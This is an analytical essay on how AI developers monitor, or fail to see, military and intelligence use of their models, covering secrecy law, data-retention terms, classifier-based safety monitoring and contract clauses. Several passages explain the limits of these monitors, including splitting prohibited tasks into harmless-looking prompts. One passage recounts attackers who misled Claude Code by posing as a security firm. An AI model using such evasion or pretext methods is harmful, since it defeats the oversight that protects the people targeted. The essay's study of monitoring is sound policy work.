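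Criminal law backs this up. Under the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, someone who lawfully holds national defense information and willfully gives it to a person "not entitled to receive it" faces up to ten years in prison. Passing on information, rather than a document or other object, is a crime under this section only if the person had reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a separate offense, with the same maximum, to knowingly and willfully give an unauthorized person classified information about communications intelligence, which includes the interception of foreign communications. An employee who described how an agency was using a model to sort intercepted calls could easily commit this offense.

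### An engineer with something to report

Suppose a developer's cleared engineer works inside an intelligence agency, keeping the developer's model running. She sees analysts use it to build profiles of thousands of Americans, which her employer's usage policy prohibits. The agency's lawyers have approved the work. OpenAI says its cleared staff help it verify its red lines, and one of them could face this situation.

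Her obvious next step is to tell the chief executive, but if the chief executive lacks a clearance or a need to know, she would be disclosing secrets to someone not entitled to them, even though they work for the same company. The chief executive would be at risk too, because the U.S. Code also punishes people who have defense information without authorization and willfully pass it on or keep it from the officials entitled to receive it. Pressing her to talk would also be risky for the chief executive, because the general law on principals covers inducing or aiding the offense. A drafting note to the statute gives this as the reason the statute doesn't mention either.

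eCFR's *Procedures* requires every cleared contractor to have a senior management official who holds a clearance at the company's level and must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations." This may be the chief executive in a small company, or it could be the head of its government division in a large one. Other top officers and major owners may also need clearances, or the government may let the board formally exclude them.

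To exclude an executive, the board must affirm that the executive will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which to "adversely affect" the company's performance of classified contracts. This is awkward for a developer whose chief executive is supposed to enforce red lines, because an executive who can cut off an agency for breaking them arguably holds such a position. If the executive lacks that power, colleagues who are allowed to know about the breach must enforce the red lines instead.

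The engineer could go to the senior management official, but even this may not work. The regulation concerns the company's own classified operations, and it is less clear whether it covers what an agency does with a model on its own network. Contractor staff working in a government building also follow the host's security procedures. If the agency decided that the official didn't need to know how its analysts used the model, the engineer couldn't overrule it. And an official who did find out might have to urge the board to give up a valuable contract without being able to tell all the directors why.

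### Reporting to the government

The engineer can still lawfully report to parts of the government. How well the law protects her depends on whether the work was for an intelligence agency.

On other DoW contracts, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4701* protects contractor employees who report to, among others, a member of Congress, an inspector general (a watchdog inside a government agency), an official who oversees the contract, or a manager at their own company who is responsible for dealing with misconduct. If the company punishes an employee for reporting, she can complain to an inspector general, and the department can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the department refuses or takes too long, she can sue and ask for a jury. No employment agreement can waive these rights. *Scope of subpart*, a section of the defense procurement rules, adds that the department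 may not award contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to its investigators. It also repeats a large exception in the statute, which doesn't cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities or about something an employee discovered while working for one.

The National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to DoW but are also intelligence agencies, so much of the surveillance that a developer's red line is meant to prevent would fall outside the stronger law. A weaker law, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, protects intelligence contractors' employees who go to an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, a member of a congressional intelligence committee, or a supervisor at their own company, up to its head. But it protects only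 "lawful" disclosures, so the engineer would presumably have no protection for telling her chief executive something the chief executive wasn't entitled to know.

This law leaves enforcement to the president and provides no right to sue. *What Are My IC Protections?*, a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that the inspector general of the agency concerned first reviews a reprisal complaint. The employee can then request a panel of three inspectors general from outside that agency, but the intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene it. She can also report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general under a 1998 act that covers contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019).

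An agency can also hurt an employee by revoking the clearance she needs to do her job. ODNI's guide states that agencies may not do this in reprisal for a protected disclosure, but a court may refuse to consider whether one did. *Fifth Circuit Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* (Broder and Ariail, 2024) describes a former Raytheon employee who claimed that the company had retaliated against him. A federal appeals court held that the courts had no jurisdiction because he had lost his job as a result of the government's decision to revoke his clearance. His claim was under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, but other contractor employees could face the same difficulty.

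Even if the engineer were fully protected from reprisal, she might have nothing to report that the law covers. The intelligence statute covers violations of federal law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and specific dangers to public health or safety. It doesn't mention breaches of a supplier's usage policy. If she accepts the agency's legal advice, she may have seen nothing worse than a breach of contract. She could argue that profiling thousands of people was an abuse of authority, but she would be risking her career on how an inspector general interprets that term. Even if the inspector general took up the case, neither reprisal statute would require anyone to tell the developer the result.

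Agencies have their own reasons to provide an official way to report violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2022) reports the argument that employees who trust the official process are more likely to use it, while those who don't may keep quiet or expose secrets by taking their complaint elsewhere. An engineer who has no official way to report that a red line has been crossed might be tempted to call a journalist.

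### Secrecy law in other countries

A multinational developer faces the same problem in every country where its staff hold clearances. In Israel, section 113 of the Penal Law covers secret information. Maarav's *The Secret of the Secret*, an essay on Israeli secrecy law, quotes one of its definitions of a secret as "any piece of information national security requires would be kept secret". Under another, how a person received the information can be enough to show that it is secret. An employee therefore can't assume she is free to discuss information just because it isn't marked secret.

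An Israeli engineer at an American developer's subsidiary might learn on an army base that a unit is using the model to choose targets without human review. Almost everything she knows about this could count as secret under those definitions. She wouldn't escape the law by flying to the United States to tell headquarters, because the State of Israel's *Penal Law 5737-1977* (2013) also applies to offenses against national security committed abroad. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Official Secrets* argues that the country's ban on breaching official secrecy is too broad because it covers even disclosures that harm nobody. The institute proposes a public interest defense for public servants, but that might not help an engineer at a private company.

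If a subsidiary says it has nothing to report, headquarters can't tell whether its staff have seen nothing wrong, haven't seen how the customer uses the model, or are legally barred from saying. Microsoft has said it will review how it manages security clearances in certain countries, which suggests it sees a practical problem here. A company can at least record which employees hold foreign clearances, so that it knows whose reports may be incomplete.

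American rules cause similar trouble for foreign developers. A US subsidiary may share classified information with its parent company only if the parent also has the necessary clearance, and any foreign person at the parent needs written authorization from the agency.

### What a spy could learn from the logs

Operational security means keeping an adversary from using small details, many of them unclassified, to work out plans. Prompts are full of such details. An officer preparing a raid might ask a model to translate a dialect spoken in one province, summarize the tide tables for a port and compare the ranges of two helicopters. None of these prompts contains a target or a date, but someone who read all of them could make a good guess at both.

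Figures can reveal sensitive information even when they include none of the underlying content. Under US rules, a contractor can usually publish the total value of a classified contract, unless the figure would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive area of research or classified quantities of weapons. Consumption data raises the same problem. If one regional command suddenly tripled its use of a model, that information would be useful to an adversary in the region.

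The agency may keep its own logs. A copy held by the developer gives spies a second target, possibly with weaker defenses, and if the developer serves several governments, a single break-in could expose them all. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the emails of senior US officials. Logs of military prompts would be at least as attractive to spies as those emails. A short list of prompts flagged by a classifier might be more useful to them than the full log, because the classifier would already have picked out many of the sensitive ones.

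This is a strong objection to sending logs to the developer, but a weaker one to reviewing them on the agency's own network. A cleared reviewer could read them there without making another copy, or the agency's system could release only a yearly total of flagged prompts.

Questions can leak information too. If a developer's executive calls a contractor the morning after a raid to ask whether the model was involved, the contractor's staff and anyone listening in learn that the developer suspects it was. The contractor's answer could reveal more. If it truthfully says no after nine operations and declines to comment after the tenth, its refusal implies that the model was used in the tenth. This is why US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny anything about a subject. The contractor's cleared staff are also not allowed to discuss classified information over an unsecured phone, so a casual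 call is the wrong place to ask for it.

The dispute over the Maduro raid doesn't show how serious this danger is. In the part of his memo that the court quotes, Michael cited the question as further evidence of a hostile attitude but didn't allege that it had caused a leak.

Operational security also becomes a weaker reason for secrecy over time. The date of a raid is extremely sensitive the day before and much less so a year later, although the methods behind it may need protection for longer.

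### Reading, asking and counting

Reading customer content is the hardest kind of investigation to justify. Unless the contract allows it, it breaks the supplier's promise of confidentiality, and if the content is classified, the reader also needs a clearance and a need to know. But US rules require a cleared contractor to have a system to verify that the classified information in its custody is used only for lawful and authorized government purposes. A prime contractor that stores an agency's classified prompts on its own systems therefore can't ignore how they are used. The rule only requires it to verify that the use is lawful and authorized, though, and a developer's own limits may be stricter.

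A developer does not break a promise of confidentiality by asking a question. When Microsoft suspended services to the Israeli ministry, it invited the ministry to show that its use had complied with the terms. Secrecy law generally doesn't make it a crime to ask, either. In wartime, US law makes it a crime to try to elicit information about military operations, but only if the person asking intends it to reach the enemy. The legal risk falls mainly on the person who answers, which is a good reason to put questions to someone authorized to release the information rather than to an engineer or contractor who happens to know it. Operational security affects when and how to ask. If a developer asks every customer the same general questions on a fixed date each year, the timing reveals nothing about a customer's operations.

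Confidentiality, classification and operational security don't generally prevent a developer from studying its own invoices, support tickets and emails, as long as they contain nothing classified and it protects them well. A developer with cleared engineers should expect the most useful facts to be missing from those records.

An agency's refusal to answer questions about an operation proves little by itself, because an agency that follows the rules may also have to keep the operation secret. A refusal is more worrying when the question is about a category of use, such as whether a person approves each strike, because officials can usually seek permission to release an answer that reveals no operational details.

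## What developers can see in commercial, enterprise and government deployments

How much a developer needs to ask a government depends on how much the developer can already see. On an ordinary business account, it can see a good deal and usually keeps prompts for about a month. A government agency can reduce what the developer sees by getting an exemption from prompt storage, buying the model through a cloud provider, or running it on a government network.

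### Ordinary business accounts

Suppose a city police force pays for access to an OpenAI model through an API, which lets its software send prompts and receive answers. Under its API terms, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can contain the force's prompts, the model's responses and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

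Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. If its classifiers flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Five years after a suspicious week, Anthropic might still be able to tell that the force's account had triggered a classifier, but not what any officer had typed.

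Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a slightly different account. It says the company doesn't keep conversations by default, except those with "Covered Models", which Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic keeps conversations with all of them for at least 30 days.

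The longer record exists because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions state-sponsored espionage and attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations of the business customers this rule affects. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

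Software therefore does nearly all of the monitoring. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. But a person at Anthropic would probably see the police force's prompts only if a classifier had flagged them, so what the company learns about a customer depends on what it built its classifiers to detect. The extra safeguards on Fable 5 concentrate on cyberattacks and biology. An officer who asked for a list of everyone who had attended three protests might not trigger them.

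### Agreements to store nothing

Many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their prompts, so developers offer them zero data retention (ZDR). Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic normally doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. But if its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years.

OpenAI offers two exemptions, Zero Data Retention (ZDR) and Modified Abuse Monitoring, that keep customer content out of its abuse logs, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse. ZDR also stops some features from storing conversations for the customer's own later use. OpenAI must approve each customer, which then becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's policies. At a bank, this means the compliance department watches the traders, but a ministry may be checking its own conduct.

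OpenAI can withdraw part of the exemption if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, then store the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. It must first notify the customer in writing, so an agency misusing the model would be warned before OpenAI started collecting evidence. OpenAI would also have no stored copy of most of the agency's earlier content.

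In the second half of 2026, both companies announced systems that look for patterns over time without showing the text to the developer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to restrict the account, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

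Anthropic's equivalent is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers, including some in the public sector, helped design it. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal work, though Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply.

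Both designs work well when the customer and the developer want to catch the same person. A bank or a defense ministry would want to know if a thief were using its account. But if the ministry itself is breaking the usage policy, sending it an alert only reveals that a classifier has detected the violation. OpenAI's design is somewhat better in this case because the company at least learns what type of activity the system found. That might be enough to justify asking the customer about it, if one of the categories corresponds to a red line such as mass surveillance.

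### Clio and the study of patterns

A developer can also study overall use of its model without looking for violations. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this in December 2024, and its *Commercial Customers* help pages include an article explaining Clio to businesses. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out names and other private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a further check removes summaries that still reveal something private. An analyst can see, for example, that many people use Claude to debug websites, but not who they are or what they wrote.

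In principle, Clio's approach would suit a sovereign customer. A summary could show that a tenth of an agency's use consisted of matching phone records to names without exposing an operation. But Clio's minimum group sizes exist to hide what any one customer does, so the ordinary version wouldn't produce that summary. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said it also ran the system on some API traffic for safety investigations and let only authorized staff see those results. It excluded some customers, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements. Agencies with the most sensitive work are the most likely to have such agreements. Clio also can't study conversations that Anthropic's systems never receive, including those on Claude Gov.

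### When a cloud provider runs the model

A ministry can buy the same Claude model from Amazon in two ways. If it uses Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data and retains it under the same rules as data from its own API. If it uses Bedrock, AWS processes the data and Anthropic gets no copy. According to Anthropic, Google's cloud also offers one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. A procurement officer who chooses between them on price or convenience could also be deciding whether the developer will have any data to examine later.

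On Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic processes the data for Claude, while Microsoft processes it for OpenAI's models and states that it doesn't make prompts and outputs available to OpenAI. Microsoft's abuse monitoring starts with algorithms that look for signs of repeated violations. When they find some, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs, which another AI model usually reviews. Microsoft employees can read content only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, and a manager must approve their access. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend the account.

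Some customers handle information that they have no right to show to Microsoft's staff, so the company lets them apply for modified abuse monitoring. Applicants must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program, and Microsoft may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. For an approved customer, Microsoft stops storing prompts for review and its employees stop reading them. Automated checks may continue while the model is answering, and if they detect severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

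Under AWS's terms, customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until December 31, 2026. After that, the usual 30-day storage will apply to them too.

Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies, goes further. Under Microsoft's terms for OpenAI models there, not all abuse monitoring features are switched on, and the customer is responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect and reduce misuse. Content filters are on by default, but an agency can apply to change them. The terms also say that none of the enabled features stores customer data at rest. That may have changed since the terms were published in 2025, because Microsoft has brought its service for building AI agents to Azure Government, as announced in *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). An agency that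 monitors itself can catch an official who uses the model to look up a former spouse, but it is much less likely to report a program that its own leaders ordered.

### The Pentagon's unclassified platform

Most military users in the United States will probably meet these models through GenAI.mil, an internal website where they can chat with commercial AI products. DoW opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the site in February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and DoW added it in August, along with a version of Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that 3 million people can use them.

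*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, DoW's standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The standard concerns how well a system protects data, so clearance doesn't show whether Google, OpenAI or xAI can read a prompt, or who receives an alert. There seems to be no detailed public account of the monitoring on GenAI.mil.

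The work there is mostly routine. ChatGPT Mil is meant for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Vincent cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who gave travel forms as an example. A developer has little reason to investigate that kind of use, but 3 million people will find others, and an unclassified system can still hold purchased location data about Americans. Claude was also supposed to join the platform, until Anthropic and the department disagreed over the company's red lines.

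### Claude Gov

Anthropic could see almost nothing of how its model was used in classified work. According to the undisputed facts in the August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Department of War or to a prime contractor. It could not read the prompts or the monitoring tool's risk scores. The tool could not block anything, and Anthropic's usage policy restricted use only by contract.

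Some protection remained in the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and the court listed this training first among the protections on the commercial version, some of which Claude Gov shares. A model might refuse a request because of its training even if nobody is watching. But Anthropic doesn't learn of refusals inside a classified network, and the model can't tell from its training whether the phone records it is given were obtained with a warrant or bought from a data broker.

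The risk scores are the most frustrating part of the arrangement because a tool already existed to measure what the developer would like to know, and whoever runs the platform could presumably read the results. Scores for single prompts are a poor way to detect surveillance, but a rise in the number of high scores would still have given Anthropic a reason to ask about a category of use.

Anthropic's inability to see how the military used Claude also helped it in court. The government had justified the supply-chain-risk designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It later backed away from this claim, and the court found that Anthropic did not have the access to do so. A developer that could see military prompts in real time, or that had controls it could change remotely, would have found it harder to prove that it posed no danger.

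### OpenAI's classified deployment

OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI says it protects these limits by keeping its models in the cloud and not supplying them for edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer). Every request should therefore pass through the safety stack, which OpenAI runs at its own discretion, and the company can update the classifiers while the system is in service. Cleared engineers help the department use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI concludes that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

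In an internal memo on February 27, 2026, which *The Information* later published, Amodei called the safety layer in the deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department were saying as lies. He wrote it hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company, and a day before OpenAI published its description of the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the memo because the government relied on it in the litigation. Amodei was well informed and may have been right, but he was also a rival, and the passages the court quoted contain no test of the system.

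OpenAI wrote that other developers had reduced their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's account of Claude Gov largely supports this claim. On paper, OpenAI has the stronger position because it runs controls that Anthropic lacked and has people with security clearances who might see the results.

This supports the claim to verify more strongly for the red line on autonomous weapons than for the one on surveillance. The cloud-only design is useful against autonomous weapons because a drone that loses its connection also loses the model. But a model in a data center could still draw up a list of targets that a weapon then attacks without further human approval. Surveillance is harder to detect because OpenAI's classifiers, like any others, have difficulty telling it from ordinary data matching. OpenAI reduced this problem in March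 2026, when it announced the department's assurance that DoW intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. Surveillance would be most likely in those agencies, though other parts of the department also hold data about Americans.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its description who receives a classifier's alert, whether the cleared researchers may read the prompt that caused it, or whether OpenAI can block a request if DoW objects. If alerts go only to DoW, OpenAI cannot verify much. If an OpenAI employee can read the flagged prompts, question the users and report a breach to someone with authority to suspend the service, then "independently verify" fairly describes at least part of the arrangement.

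A test would be better evidence than a description. Cleared outsiders could send a mixture of permitted and prohibited tasks through the classified system, then publish the share of each that the safety stack flagged. Some prohibited tasks should be split into many harmless-looking prompts, since a classifier that catches only blatant requests would miss most of what worries people. The testers would also need to follow several alerts to see whether anyone at OpenAI acted on them. The results needn't reveal a real operation. If the system missed most of the prohibited tasks, or the alerts never reached OpenAI, Amodei's phrase would be accurate. A year with no reported violations would prove little, because a system that failed to detect violations would also report none.

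DoW has also accepted a risk, because a developer that can update its classifiers can cause a model to refuse a legitimate request during an operation, if only by mistake. DoW wrongly attributed a similar power to Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement suggests that DoW will accept a supplier having some technical control, at least when the two are on good terms.

### Isolated systems and foreign governments

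Google and Microsoft both offer models on systems with no connection to the public internet. Google has sold a version of Gemini since 2025 that runs on hardware in the customer's data center, and Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2024. A fully disconnected system can still be monitored, but only people inside the network can see the results. Unlike OpenAI, neither company has publicly claimed that it can independently verify how a classified customer uses its models. Even less is known about what xAI can see of Grok's use on government networks.

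Foreign governments often want their data to stay in their own country, which can reduce what the developer sees. OpenAI lets API customers store their content in places such as the United Kingdom, Japan and India, but they must first be approved for abuse monitoring controls, generally Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. A British ministry that chose local storage would therefore keep most of its content out of OpenAI's abuse logs. European customers can instead accept storage with encrypted logs, or human review of flagged content. Storage in the United Arab Emirates requires separate approval from OpenAI, which doesn't publish its criteria in the API terms.

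OpenAI still keeps account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests for these customers, and it may store them elsewhere because the storage rules don't apply to them. It could study these records even though it couldn't read the ministry's prompts.

OpenAI has also dealt directly with governments since 2025 through OpenAI for Countries, a program that helps them build data centers and adapt ChatGPT for their citizens. These governments can negotiate their own terms, so an outsider can't infer from the standard API rules what OpenAI may see in their deployments.

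The table compares the main arrangements. "Not public" means that there is no clear public account.

| Deployment | What the operator keeps | Who can read it | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, covered models (Anthropic) | Prompts and outputs for 30 days; flagged content for up to two years | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic |
| OpenAI API, default terms (OpenAI) | Abuse logs, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI |
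| OpenAI API with Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Content under the customer's control | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity of alerts | OpenAI and the customer |
| Claude with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | A rolling window of data, which the customer can hold | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review | The customer reviews alerts; Anthropic's real-time safeguards still apply |
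| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock (AWS) | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, unless exempt | AWS staff, for flagged content | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft) | Samples of suspicious content, unless exempt | Authorized Microsoft staff | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Azure Government (Microsoft, 2025 terms) | No customer content at rest | The agency, from its own records | Mainly the agency; content filters are on by default |
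| Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Claude Gov (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) | Risk scores for prompts; other logs not public | Not Anthropic | Not Anthropic |
| OpenAI's classified cloud (OpenAI) | Not public | Not public; OpenAI says cleared staff are involved | OpenAI, by its own account |

### Covert users and declared customers

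Developers investigate states that hide their use of a model, and they publish what they find. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organizations around the world, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed the accounts, and informed the authorities and the organizations it had identified as affected.

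OpenAI has published similar reports. In October 2025 it said it had closed accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. Some of the accounts' users had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media. In February 2026 it reported that a user connected with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit reports about a campaign against critics of the government. This looks very much like the use that developers' surveillance rules are meant to prevent. OpenAI could describe it in detail because the user had entered the reports into an account on OpenAI's own servers.

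None of these reports names a government that was paying for the model under its own agreement. Neither company sells its services in China, so the Chinese users weren't declared customers who had broken their contracts. No other threat report from OpenAI or Anthropic appears to identify a declared government customer as the violator. The closest public example from a large supplier is Microsoft's statement about Israel's Ministry of Defense, which followed newspaper reporting.

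Perhaps declared customers behave better. They have signed the rules, they can ask for exceptions, and a ministry with a contract has more to lose than a hacker with a stolen credit card. But a developer would also publish nothing if it couldn't see a violation, if classification rules prevented it from describing one, or if it preferred to settle the matter quietly with an important client. The threat reports don't show which explanation is right. They come mostly from services where the developer holds the conversations, and it often doesn't hold those from the most sensitive government work. A Chinese official with an ordinary ChatGPT account was therefore easier for a developer to investigate than an American officer using Claude Gov.

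## What government contracts let a developer ask or refuse

When a developer can't see how a government uses its model, what it can learn depends largely on the contract. A contract can give the developer the right to limit how the government uses the model, to be told about that use, to check it, and to suspend or end the service. It can include one of these rights without the others. For example, it can prohibit a use without letting the developer check for it.

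Anthropic had two firm limits on how the Department of War could use Claude Gov, but it couldn't read the department's prompts, and the department had no known duty to report to the company. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a Bloomberg reporter later asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he didn't know.

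### What an any-lawful-use clause removes

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

The department has a practical case for this. It now has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, and few commanders could keep eight usage policies in mind during an operation. The law also binds the department regardless of a supplier's terms.

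A contract's usage terms affect what a developer can usefully ask. Suppose an agency buys the phone-location records of a whole city and has a model attach names to them. If the contract bans mass surveillance, the developer needs to ask only whether the agency did this, because a yes would establish a breach. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, the developer would also have to ask whether doing so was lawful. The agency's own lawyers would answer that question, perhaps in an opinion the developer isn't cleared to read.

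During the negotiations, Amodei pointed out that US law permits some domestic surveillance, according to emails from the court record that The Next Web (2026) describes. *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* cites the government's purchases of personal data, which need no warrant.

The law is even less help with weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main restriction is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires that such weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its directives. Hegseth's memorandum also created a monthly board that can waive requirements that don't come from statute, and it named testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. Because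 the department can change some of the rules itself, it has a good deal of control over what counts as lawful use.

An any-lawful-use clause doesn't rule out the other three rights. A contract could permit every lawful use and still require the customer to report quarterly on certain kinds of use. But the clause removes the most obvious reason for such a report, because the developer no longer has limits of its own to enforce.

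### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

When the Department of War asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions, the company agreed to drop most of them. It refused to give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Michael told Amodei that the guardrails were "just not workable" and that the department drew no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

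The two sides then exchanged drafts and disagreed partly over the phrase "as appropriate". *A Tale of Three Contracts*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's account based partly on private sources, describes a clause in which the department promised appropriate human oversight and said it would "monitor and retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", but only "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw those last two words as a loophole. If an officer decided that an override was inappropriate because an enemy might seize it, the department could remove the override and still comply. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson complaining of "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

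That clause also left the monitoring to the department. The quoted wording would not have required the department to tell Anthropic what it found, even without "as appropriate".

According to Mowshowitz, the parties were close to agreement on weapons, and the last real obstacle was the department's wish to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If he is right, the dispute was much narrower than their public statements suggested, but it concerned the kind of use a developer would find hardest to detect.

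### Intent and evidence in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's agreement also starts by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clauses OpenAI has published then add limits. The weapons clause prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring under some constraint.

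On March 2, 2026, OpenAI announced two additional sentences in its contract with the department. The first bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the department says it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through personal data that it buys. This goes further than US law, so it gives OpenAI a contractual limit to ask about. But a breach would be hard to establish, because "intentionally" and "deliberate" require evidence of intent.

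Suppose an analyst is looking for a foreign courier. He gives the model a purchased file of phone locations in El Paso and asks which phones crossed the border twice in a week and stopped at a certain warehouse. The model lists 300 phones and, because he asked it to be thorough, adds the owners' names, employers and relatives. Most of the owners are Americans. A full log would contain the file, the prompt and all 300 profiles, but it wouldn't show whether the analyst wanted profiles of Americans or got them as a by-product of his search for the courier. Amodei had warned the department that Claude could collect more about Americans than the user intended. Collection like that might not breach a ban on intentional surveillance.

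Logs would still help show intent. If the same office ran the search every morning for two months and then asked about individual Americans, that would be hard to explain as an accident. But the best evidence of purpose is in the analyst's orders, the legal advice and the office's emails, all of which the agency holds. To enforce a rule about intent, OpenAI would need answers from officials as well as access to prompts, and none of the published clauses requires officials to answer.

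The word "surveillance" is also ambiguous. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, read the new sentences as an unscrupulous department lawyer might. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could call a search of purchased data mere analysis. The lawyer could also argue that a single search is neither tracking nor monitoring, because both words imply continuing activity. This reading is strained, since the clause explicitly mentions purchased data, and Carson himself thought the amendment was an improvement if the department applied it in good faith. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* lists the meaning of "mass domestic surveillance" first among the points that OpenAI should clarify.

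OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so the department couldn't loosen the limits by changing its policies. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but identifies the surveillance statutes only by the years Congress passed them, without specifying a version. Mowshowitz reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's interpretation.

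Still, no other developer has published this much of a classified agreement. The agreement limits how the department may use the model. OpenAI says it can check compliance through its safety stack and cleared staff, and that it has the right to terminate if the department violates the terms. It has published no clause that requires the department to tell OpenAI how it uses the model.

### Google and the eight agreements of May 2026

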